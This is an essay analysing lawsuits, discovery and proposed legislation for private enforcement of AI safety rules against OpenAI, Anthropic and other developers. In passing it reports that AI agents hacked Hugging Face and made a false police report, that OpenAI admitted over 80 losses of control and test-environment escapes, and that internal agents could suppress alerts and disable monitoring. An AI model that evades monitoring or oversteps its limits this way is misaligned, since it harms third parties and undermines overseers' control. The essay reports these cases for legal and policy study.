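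The plaintiffs say they were themselves injured because they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the harms these models threaten, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Public Citizen, a consumer group founded in 1971, should easily be able to show that its mission predates the dispute. All four groups will need evidence of what work their staff stopped doing and why. If only one group can provide it, that group can continue the suit alone.

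Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* takes its facts largely from the press and the companies. Of its first 15 footnotes, ten cite news or magazine reports. Three cite documents written by OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, or Anthropic, and two cite a Stanford University article that quotes Altman. None of the 15 cites an internal document. Several of the news reports quote executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

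Such evidence is enough to start a lawsuit, because at this stage a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. At trial, news reports would usually be inadmissible as proof of the events they describe. The companies' own statements are more useful, since California's rules of evidence let a plaintiff use a defendant's statements against it. For example, Anthropic warned in the filing for its planned sale of shares that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic would find it hard to dismiss this warning as rhetoric, because it gave the warning to investors.

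The complaint's evidence is also stronger against some defendants than others. All the specific incidents in its opening paragraph, including the attack on Hugging Face and a false report to the Philadelphia police, involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The introduction relies more on warnings about future AI in its case against Google, Meta and SpaceX. A warning that AI could destroy civilisation does not show that Meta's next model would do so, or that Meta has handled its current models badly.

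When the nonprofits sued, Meta declined to comment and the other defendants did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all voiced support in October for an industry-wide slowdown. The plaintiffs can cite this as an admission that slowing down is feasible. The companies can answer that the three executives supported a slowdown that would bind the whole industry, whereas a court order would bind only the five defendants.

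### California's suit against OpenAI

Four days later, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the same court.

| | Nonprofits' suit | California's suit |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Five developers | OpenAI |
| Legal basis | UCL | UCL and public nuisance |
| Must the plaintiff have lost money? | Yes | No |
| Main allegation | Building ever more capable AI is too dangerous | OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public |
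| Order sought | A freeze on more capable models | Changes to OpenAI's practices, penalties and surrender of profits |

California has a narrower and more conventional case. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that society's gains from unsafe tests don't justify endangering so many outsiders. A judge could accept this without deciding whether humanity should build more powerful AI. The state can also rely on OpenAI's admission to the attorney general of more than 80 losses of control, which the nonprofits could not have obtained themselves.

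Even so, much of the state's evidence comes from reports OpenAI chose to publish. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites the company's October report that agents used inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. If candid reports become evidence against developers, they may publish less, and outsiders would then depend more on discovery.

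The state's investigation had produced little else. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public or redacted material and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Bonta's office says nobody outside the company knows the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered the office's "detailed questions".

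OpenAI denies stonewalling. A spokesperson said the company had briefed the attorney general's office multiple times and had not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). OpenAI also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. The accusation and the denial could both be partly true, because a company can brief officials several times and still withhold the records they need to check what it told them.

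If a state attorney general received so little, an NGO that only asks for records should expect nothing, because it cannot issue a subpoena before it sues. Once it has filed a case, it has largely the same discovery tools as the state, and a judge can order a company to comply and fine it if it refuses. The nonprofits may therefore get more from a successful lawsuit than California got from its investigation, if their case survives long enough and they can afford to pursue it.

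### How discovery could open internal records

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that California's suit could lead to a court order for better safeguards and, through discovery, to a fuller account of what happened. Discovery could supply almost everything that outsiders have been unable to find out. Suppose that an NGO sued over GPT-5.3-Codex. It could demand:

1. usage records that show how widely OpenAI's staff used the model;
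2. drafts and messages that show what the authors of the ambiguous table meant;
3. internal assessments of the safeguards;
4. testimony from the employees who approved the release.

The NGO could also subpoena evaluators and former employees. A confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse them from testifying, although the judge may restrict who hears the testimony.

An NGO's suit must first survive attempts to dismiss it early. In California, a defendant can file a demurrer, arguing that the plaintiff would have no valid claim even if every alleged fact were true. A successful demurrer can end the case. Discovery can begin while the judge considers the demurrer, but the judge may pause or limit it. A company can also ask the court to strike claims based on its speech about public issues. That motion normally halts discovery, although some public-interest suits are exempt.

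Developers already seek early dismissal of suits by private plaintiffs. In late November, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss claims by survivors and victims' families over a mass shooting at Florida State University (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Such motions sometimes fail. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of a mother's suit against Google and the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, seven months after she filed it (Dinçer, 2025, *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*). Her son had killed himself after becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot. The judge treated the chatbot platform as a product and rejected the companies' free-speech defence at that stage. The nonprofits, by contrast, have no single victim whose injury they can trace to one product.

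**Trade secrecy** can narrow what the plaintiff receives. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), people injured in an accident wanted the formula for the rubber in a tyre. A California appeals court refused because they had not explained specifically why they needed it to prove their case. An NGO that asks for a model's weights could fail for the same reason. It would do better to ask for the messages in which staff discussed an alert, and to explain which fact those messages would prove.

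If the secrets are necessary to the case, the judge will usually issue a protective order, which limits who may see them and for what purpose. The order might let the NGO's lawyers and outside experts see them, but not its own staff. It might also forbid the lawyers to show a log of dangerous incidents to the attorney general or to warn other companies about them. The NGO should therefore ask from the start for permission to share evidence of lawbreaking or danger with officials.

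California's courts presume that their records are open, and a judge may seal a document only to protect an interest that outweighs public access. This presumption covers documents that the parties file for the judge to rely on in deciding the case, but not the thousands of pages that one side gives the other without filing them. If the parties settle before trial, most of those pages may never become public.

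**Cost** may stop an NGO even if the law favors it. Five large companies can file many motions, and the NGO must answer each one. It must also pay to search the records the companies hand over, which could include millions of test transcripts. Courts can award legal fees at the end, but the NGO must pay its staff and experts until then.

Suitable experts are scarce, because many of the people who understand these systems work for the defendants, own shares in them or hope to work with them. An expert's opinion must also have a sound basis. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the California Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of an expert who predicted that a small dental company would have become a world leader. A court might exclude an estimate of the chance of human extinction on the same ground, but probably not an explanation of why a test environment was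 insecure.

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI shows that an NGO can benefit from discovery someone else paid for. During the trial, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to revisit his 2025 agreement on OpenAI's restructuring in light of the new evidence, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The nonprofits suing the five developers could similarly use whatever becomes public in California's case.

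### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

AI developers can also use discovery against NGOs. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed two groups as part of its litigation with Musk, Encode and the Midas Project, both of which had criticised its restructuring. Encode had also supported SB 53. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel.

Calvin said OpenAI demanded his communications about SB 53 with lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described a nearly identical demand that also covered journalists and other advocacy groups. Both denied receiving money from Musk, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

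Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that the company wanted to look for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said that service by a sheriff was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had only suggested ways to harmonise SB 53 with other standards and had not opposed it.

This explains why OpenAI might ask who funded Encode, but much less well why it needed the group's correspondence with lawmakers about a safety bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly warned that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", though he agreed that Musk was a real adversary.

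If an NGO suing under the UCL claims to have diverted resources, the defendant is entitled to test the claim by asking for budgets, timesheets and emails about the NGO's priorities. Aetna questioned the medical association's employees under oath about how it tracked its expenses. A developer might also ask an NGO about its contacts with the developer's own staff, which could discourage employees from confiding in it. The NGO can object on grounds of relevance, privacy and freedom of association. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit relied on freedom of association to protect a political campaign's private internal messages. But a small group would have to pay lawyers to make these objections, and it could not promise its sources that a judge would accept them.

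### Should a judge set AI policy?

A freeze on the most capable AI would affect national security, medicine and the economy, and judges lack the staff and democratic mandate to weigh all of these effects. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a California appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to hear an Unfair Competition Law (UCL) suit over nursing home staffing levels, because deciding it would have meant doing a regulator's job. AI companies can argue that comparing the capabilities of unreleased models is much harder than counting nurses' hours. According to Mondaq's *Lawsuits Against Web Scraping To Train AI*, a federal judge dismissed another complaint against AI companies and objected to its policy grievances and its comparison of AI with nuclear weapons.

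The nonprofits can reply that courts have long decided whether dangerous activities are unlawful, and that refusing to decide lets the companies set the policy themselves. California's courts have sometimes used public nuisance law against an entire industry. In 2017 an appeals court upheld much of a judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. But local governments had filed that case in 2000, and the companies did not settle until 2019, for $305 million. Oklahoma's Supreme Court did the opposite in 2021, refusing to apply nuisance law to an opioid manufacturer and leaving the policy to legislators.

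This objection has more force against the nonprofits' freeze than against California's request for better safeguards. To enforce the freeze, a judge would need to decide what makes one model "more capable" than another, when a new model might be better at mathematics and worse at hacking. In a copyright case, a federal court refused a preliminary injunction against Anthropic because the requested order was too broad and not needed to prevent irreparable harm, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). A judge could more easily order a company to isolate its test environments from the internet, monitor its agents and report escapes.

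If the nonprofits want the freeze to start before trial, California law generally requires them, but not the state, to provide a bond that would compensate the companies if the order turned out to be wrong. With five developers and billions of dollars at stake, the bond could be far more than any NGO can afford.

Intermediate orders may be more realistic. Florida, which is suing OpenAI over harm to children, has asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The court has not yet ruled. OpenAI later said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, according to Hindustan Times. The pause may have had other causes, but it shows that a developer can stop some training without shutting down its business.

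A court will not issue an injunction against a purely speculative harm. The plaintiff must show a realistic prospect of harm, and nobody can calculate the chance that a particular model will cause a catastrophe. Amodei's 25% is a personal estimate about the future of AI as a whole. Even a judge who accepted it could not infer from it how much a freeze at five companies would reduce the danger, especially if their competitors kept going.

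The plaintiffs have a good answer for less extreme harms. AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems, so a judge need not speculate whether this can happen. OpenAI's admitted losses of control also suggest that it could happen again. The nonprofits' standing does not depend on a future disaster either, because they allege that they have already spent the money. The evidence therefore better supports an order against the kind of failure that has occurred than a halt to all progress.

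**Could federal law displace these suits?** Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. In 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, and companies may argue that a national industry cannot obey a different judge in every state. Eight other attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts on 14 October, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). They want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. OpenAI could face inconsistent orders from those courts.

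But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order alone. Congress would have to pass a law that overrides it, or authorise an agency to do so, and it has not enacted a general AI safety law. Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to block state AI regulation, according to the California Department of Justice. The companies' September agreement with Trump is voluntary, so it does not override state law either. The UCL is also harder to attack as AI regulation than SB 53, because it applies to almost every business in California. A future federal law could still override both, and its wording would determine whether suits like these can continue.

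## Which changes in law would strengthen private enforcement, and at what cost?

Legislators could remove many of the obstacles that employees, unions and NGOs face. But there can be too much private enforcement as well as too little, and economists and lawyers have argued since the 1970s about how to combine it with public enforcement.

### Too much enforcement or too little?

In *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975), William Landes and Richard Posner examined a proposal to let private enforcers keep the fines they win. Suppose a breach does $1 million of harm. A public agency can deter it cheaply by catching one offender in ten and fining that offender $10 million, which makes the expected penalty $1 million. A private enforcer who keeps the $10 million has a reason to catch many more offenders. If private enforcers catch half of them, the expected penalty rises to $5 million, and companies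 spend too much to prevent a $1 million harm.

Landes and Posner also saw value in letting officials choose which breaches to pursue. Laws often cover harmless conduct that their drafters did not foresee. An agency can ignore such breaches, but an enforcer who works for profit will pursue any that are profitable.

The economist Mitchell Polinsky showed in 1980 that private enforcers can also do too little. They take only cases in which the fine covers their costs, while an agency can spend more than it collects if the deterrence is worth it. Private enforcement of SB 53 seems more likely to be too little than too much, because the law's maximum penalty is $1 million and proving a breach could mean searching millions of transcripts.

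Matthew Stephenson's *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (2005) argues that agencies should have more power to decide when private suits are allowed. An agency knows which breaches it lacks the staff to pursue, and it can change its policy faster than a legislature can amend a statute. For AI, it might allow suits over missing transparency reports but not over ambiguous promises in a safety framework. But an agency friendly to the industry might allow no suits at all. Congress would have to grant this power expressly, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that an agency cannot create a private right of action by itself.

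Private suits might also lead officials to do less. Christian Langpap and Jay Shimshack found in *Private Citizen Suits and Public Enforcement* (2010) that citizen suits under the Clean Water Act displaced some public monitoring but may have increased public sanctions. In the earlier deterrence example, if the chance of detection fell from 0.5 to 0.4 and the chance that an authority acts rose from 0.3 to 0.4, the expected penalty would rise only slightly, from $22,500 to $24,000. Displacement is a smaller worry for SB 53 because it has no routine inspections.

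### What the federal proposals say

In 2026, members of Congress published several plans for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June and introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since reworked that bill without Obernolte's formal support.

| Proposal | Audits and testing | State AI laws | Effect on private enforcers |
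|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Federally licensed private auditors | Displaces laws on model development for three years | Employees and contractors can sue over retaliation |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced (July) | Yearly independent audits, plus licensed reviewers for the largest developers | Displaces rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | The public can report incidents, but whistleblowers get no protection |
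| FRONTIER Act, revised (November) | Adds audits of AI that helps to build new models | Displaces only weaker laws | More incidents become reportable |
| SAFE AI Act outline (November) | Government evaluators inside companies | Keeps stronger laws | Developers are liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Private verification organisations | Keeps stronger laws | Developers need approval before releasing a model |

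None of these proposals is known to include a citizen suit. Under the bill described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the power to seek injunctions would go to federal and state attorneys general. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive audit and incident reports, so one of them might take an interest in a breach that another attorney general had ignored.

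Two proposals would help people whom AI has already harmed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act's liability rules ambitious. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Either might have helped Hugging Face recover its costs, but neither seems designed for an NGO that discovers a report is missing.

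The MONITOR Act would create the kind of licence that makes an unlawful release easy to prove, provided that the regulator published its approvals.

The June draft's effect on state law would matter most to NGOs in California. The draft would preserve common-law claims and general laws, so suits for public nuisance or under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) could continue. But if federal law displaced SB 53's duties, an NGO could no longer base a UCL claim on a breach of them. The NGO might rely on the new federal duties instead, but the developer would argue that Congress had left their enforcement to officials.

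Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, praises the draft's federal framework but considers the bill harmful overall, because courts might read its ban on state laws "specifically regulating" AI development too broadly. The FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban to three subjects. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, warns that if a court struck down the federal transparency duties on free-speech grounds, the Act's ban on state laws would survive, and neither level of government would have a rule.

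Opinion in Congress has since moved towards letting states go further. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three latest bills would override stronger state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject federal standards that bar states from setting stricter ones. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

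Unions would gain most from a framework proposed by Representative Pramila Jayapal, who has not yet introduced it as a bill. It would require AI companies to recognise unions and give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). A director can usually request incident logs that a union negotiator would find harder to obtain. Executives would also have to certify safety compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, which would make it easier to hold a particular person responsible for false statements.

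### Rewards and protection for insiders

A staffed whistleblower office would address two reasons insiders stay silent, the risk to their careers and the fear that nobody will act. Beri and Baker want such an office to pay informants about the same share of sanctions as the SEC does. They also suggest special visas for foreign informants, which would help engineers whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer.

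The main cost is skilled staff. Officials would have to understand training logs well enough to tell an incident from a technical disagreement, and SB 53's penalties would not pay for many such officials. Beri and Baker note that the SEC's programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. California would have to collect 4,000 maximum penalties under SB 53 to match that.

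When the SEC designed its programme, business groups objected that rewards would tempt employees to bypass their companies' compliance systems. The SEC responded with a 120-day grace period. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within that time, the SEC treats her as having reported on the earlier date, so she does not lose her place to someone who went to the SEC before her. An AI office could adopt the same rule, with an exception for urgent dangers.

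The June draft would protect contractors. Bullock criticises it for covering only reports of legal violations, which he thinks adds little to state law, but it would add more for contractors in California, whom state law leaves out. The FRONTIER Act as introduced dropped even this protection. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, any employee could report an incident through the bill's public channel, but the bill would not stop her employer from firing her for it.

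**Outside evaluators** are harder to protect, because a developer can decline to renew their contract. The June draft would partly solve this by letting licensed auditors refer violations to attorneys general and requiring developers to retain an auditor, so a company that dropped one would have to hire another.

With wider protection, more people could claim a legal right to copy sensitive files, and a developer might respond by showing its contractors less. A law could limit this by protecting only the disclosure of material reasonably needed to show the problem, and only to officials or a lawyer.

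### Audits and incident records

Mandatory audits with published findings would reduce the largest obstacle to private enforcement, outsiders' lack of evidence. For example, an audit of GPT-5.3-Codex could have given the Midas Project the facts it lacked.

Support for outside audits is broad. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants the law to require them for every frontier developer, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The companies' September agreement with President Trump already includes voluntary audits, and Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

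Publishing the auditors' findings has less support. Under the June draft, auditors would report to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and to participating state attorneys general. This would improve public enforcement but give NGOs no information they could use. Homewood and colleagues describe a compromise in which the company publishes a summary and shares the detailed results privately with key stakeholders. To help private enforcers, the summary would have to state which promises the company broke and when.

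Auditors may avoid finding problems at a company they depend on for income. Tam reports in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Bullock warns of a race to the bottom there because developers will pay their own auditors.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, supports this worry. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 industrial plants that had to commission pollution audits. Half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team check some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited cut emissions.

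The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopts part of this approach. It bars financial interests between developers and auditors, although the developer would still choose and pay its auditor. A licensed reviewer would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless the reviewer had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give the reviewer a reason to document safety problems.

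Randomly assigning auditors to developers may be impractical when there are only about five large developers and a few organisations able to audit them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that at this scale the government could do the audits itself, perhaps faster and more independently. The SAFE AI Act takes this approach, which means the government must compete with AI companies to hire experts.

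**Fuller incident records** would help outsiders find breaches that no audit covers. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the deadline at 72 hours and reads the rule as covering every escape from a test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report many of the more than 80 losses of control it has admitted.

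The same commentary notes that the bill requires little detail in a report and gives officials no power to demand documents. A public record would need the developer's name, the date it discovered the incident and a short account of what happened. Publication could wait until the developer had fixed any security flaw.

Naming companies might make them less willing to look for incidents. To address a similar problem, aviation regulators often waive penalties for people who promptly report their own near misses. An AI law could do the same for developers who report harmless incidents on time, and still penalize developers for incidents they conceal. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, supports mandatory incident reporting, according to Lau and colleagues.

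### Citizen suits and larger penalties

A citizen suit, which would not depend on the attorney general, would work best for duties that are clearly either met or not, such as publishing a framework or commissioning an audit. It should exclude standards like the FRONTIER Act's test for "acceptable" risk mitigation, because two reasonable judges could easily disagree about whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

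An AI law could require plaintiffs to give 60 days' notice before suing, as environmental statutes do. Stephenson's argument also supports an agency veto, but officials might use it to end a suit without bringing their own case, as the federal government tried to do in the NAACP's case against xAI. A safer rule would let the agency block a suit only if it prosecuted the breach itself or gave written reasons that a court could review.

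The statute would also have to tell judges how strictly to review those reasons. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), a qui tam case, the Supreme Court held that judges should grant the government's requests to dismiss in all but exceptional cases. Under that standard, judges would seldom let a suit continue over the government's objection.

**Penalties scaled to revenue** would increase the effect of each successful case. The June draft instead proposes penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* puts the caps in state laws at $1 million to $3 million. The table compares the maximum penalties for one breach that lasts 180 days.

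| Penalty rule | Developer with $600 million in revenue | Developer with $10 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, if a court counts one violation | $1 million (0.17%) | $1 million (0.01%) |
| $1 million a day | $180 million (30%) | $180 million (1.8%) |
| 3% of revenue | $18 million | $300 million |

The daily penalty could ruin the smaller company but would be bearable for the larger one. A percentage of revenue would treat them more equally, although it would have little effect on a developer with large investments and little revenue. The FRONTIER Act uses both AI spending and revenue to define large companies, and a penalty could be based on both as well.

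Larger penalties also bring back Landes and Posner's problem. An informant's 10% share of a $300 million fine would be $30 million. With the 15% chance of success used earlier, a report would be worth $4.5 million on average, more than twice the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. That might persuade many honest insiders to report, but it would also attract speculative claims. A legislature could cap the reward and still let the fine grow with the company.

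### Do the safeguards answer the objections?

Every new auditor, lawyer or expert is another person who could leak a secret. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services discovered a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data.

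Homewood and colleagues recommend secure reading rooms, records of which files each reviewer opens, and dividing the work so that no reviewer sees everything. These measures should be enough for most cases, because proving that a company filed a report late requires dates and messages, not model weights. For transcripts about weapons, a court could appoint one vetted expert to read them and answer specific questions.

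A company may settle a weak case because defending it would cost more. Critics have long made this complaint about California's Proposition 65, under which lawyers' fees have absorbed most of the money from private settlements. Lawyers now say the same of a New Jersey bill that would let chatbot users claim $5,000 for each breach of certain privacy rules, according to Al Landes's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*.

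Proposition 65 requires plaintiffs in most cases to certify that they have consulted an expert, and a court must approve settlements. An AI law could copy both rules. They would filter out the weakest claims, but defendants would still face pressure to settle because even a weak case is expensive to defend.

The European Union's Representative Actions Directive requires consumer organisations to disclose who funds a claim for compensation, and a court can stop a competitor of the defendant from funding one. With such a rule, OpenAI could have learned whether Elon Musk was funding a critic's lawsuit without demanding the critic's correspondence with lawmakers.

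Stronger private enforcement could lead companies to keep fewer written records, because engineers may stop writing candid messages if those messages can become evidence. Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would make large developers preserve forensic records of incidents, according to his office. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, so it might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face.

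A broader law could require automatic logs of everything an AI agent does, which would preserve the facts, but it could not make an engineer write that a safeguard seemed inadequate. Aviation law protects some candour by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits. The same protection for AI audits would encourage frank findings but deprive injured people of useful evidence. A legislature could bar audit reports from damages suits but allow them in suits for an injunction, where less money is at stake. Of the four objections, the proposed safeguards answer this one least well.

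OpenAI already faces suits from several states that seek different restrictions on its work, which could lead to conflicting court orders. Anthropic's draft bill would avoid such conflicts for emergency orders by letting only the Commerce Department request them, from a federal judge in Washington, D.C. Congress could also send citizen suits to a single court while still letting private parties bring them.

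This would not help with nuisance or UCL claims, which stay in state courts under any proposal that preserves general law. But a developer can usually satisfy two safety orders by obeying the stricter one. If one judge requires it to monitor all agents and another requires it to monitor only those with internet access, the developer can monitor them all. Two orders would conflict if one court told a company to delete a dangerous model and another told it to keep the model as evidence. The judges would then have to coordinate, or a higher court would have to decide.
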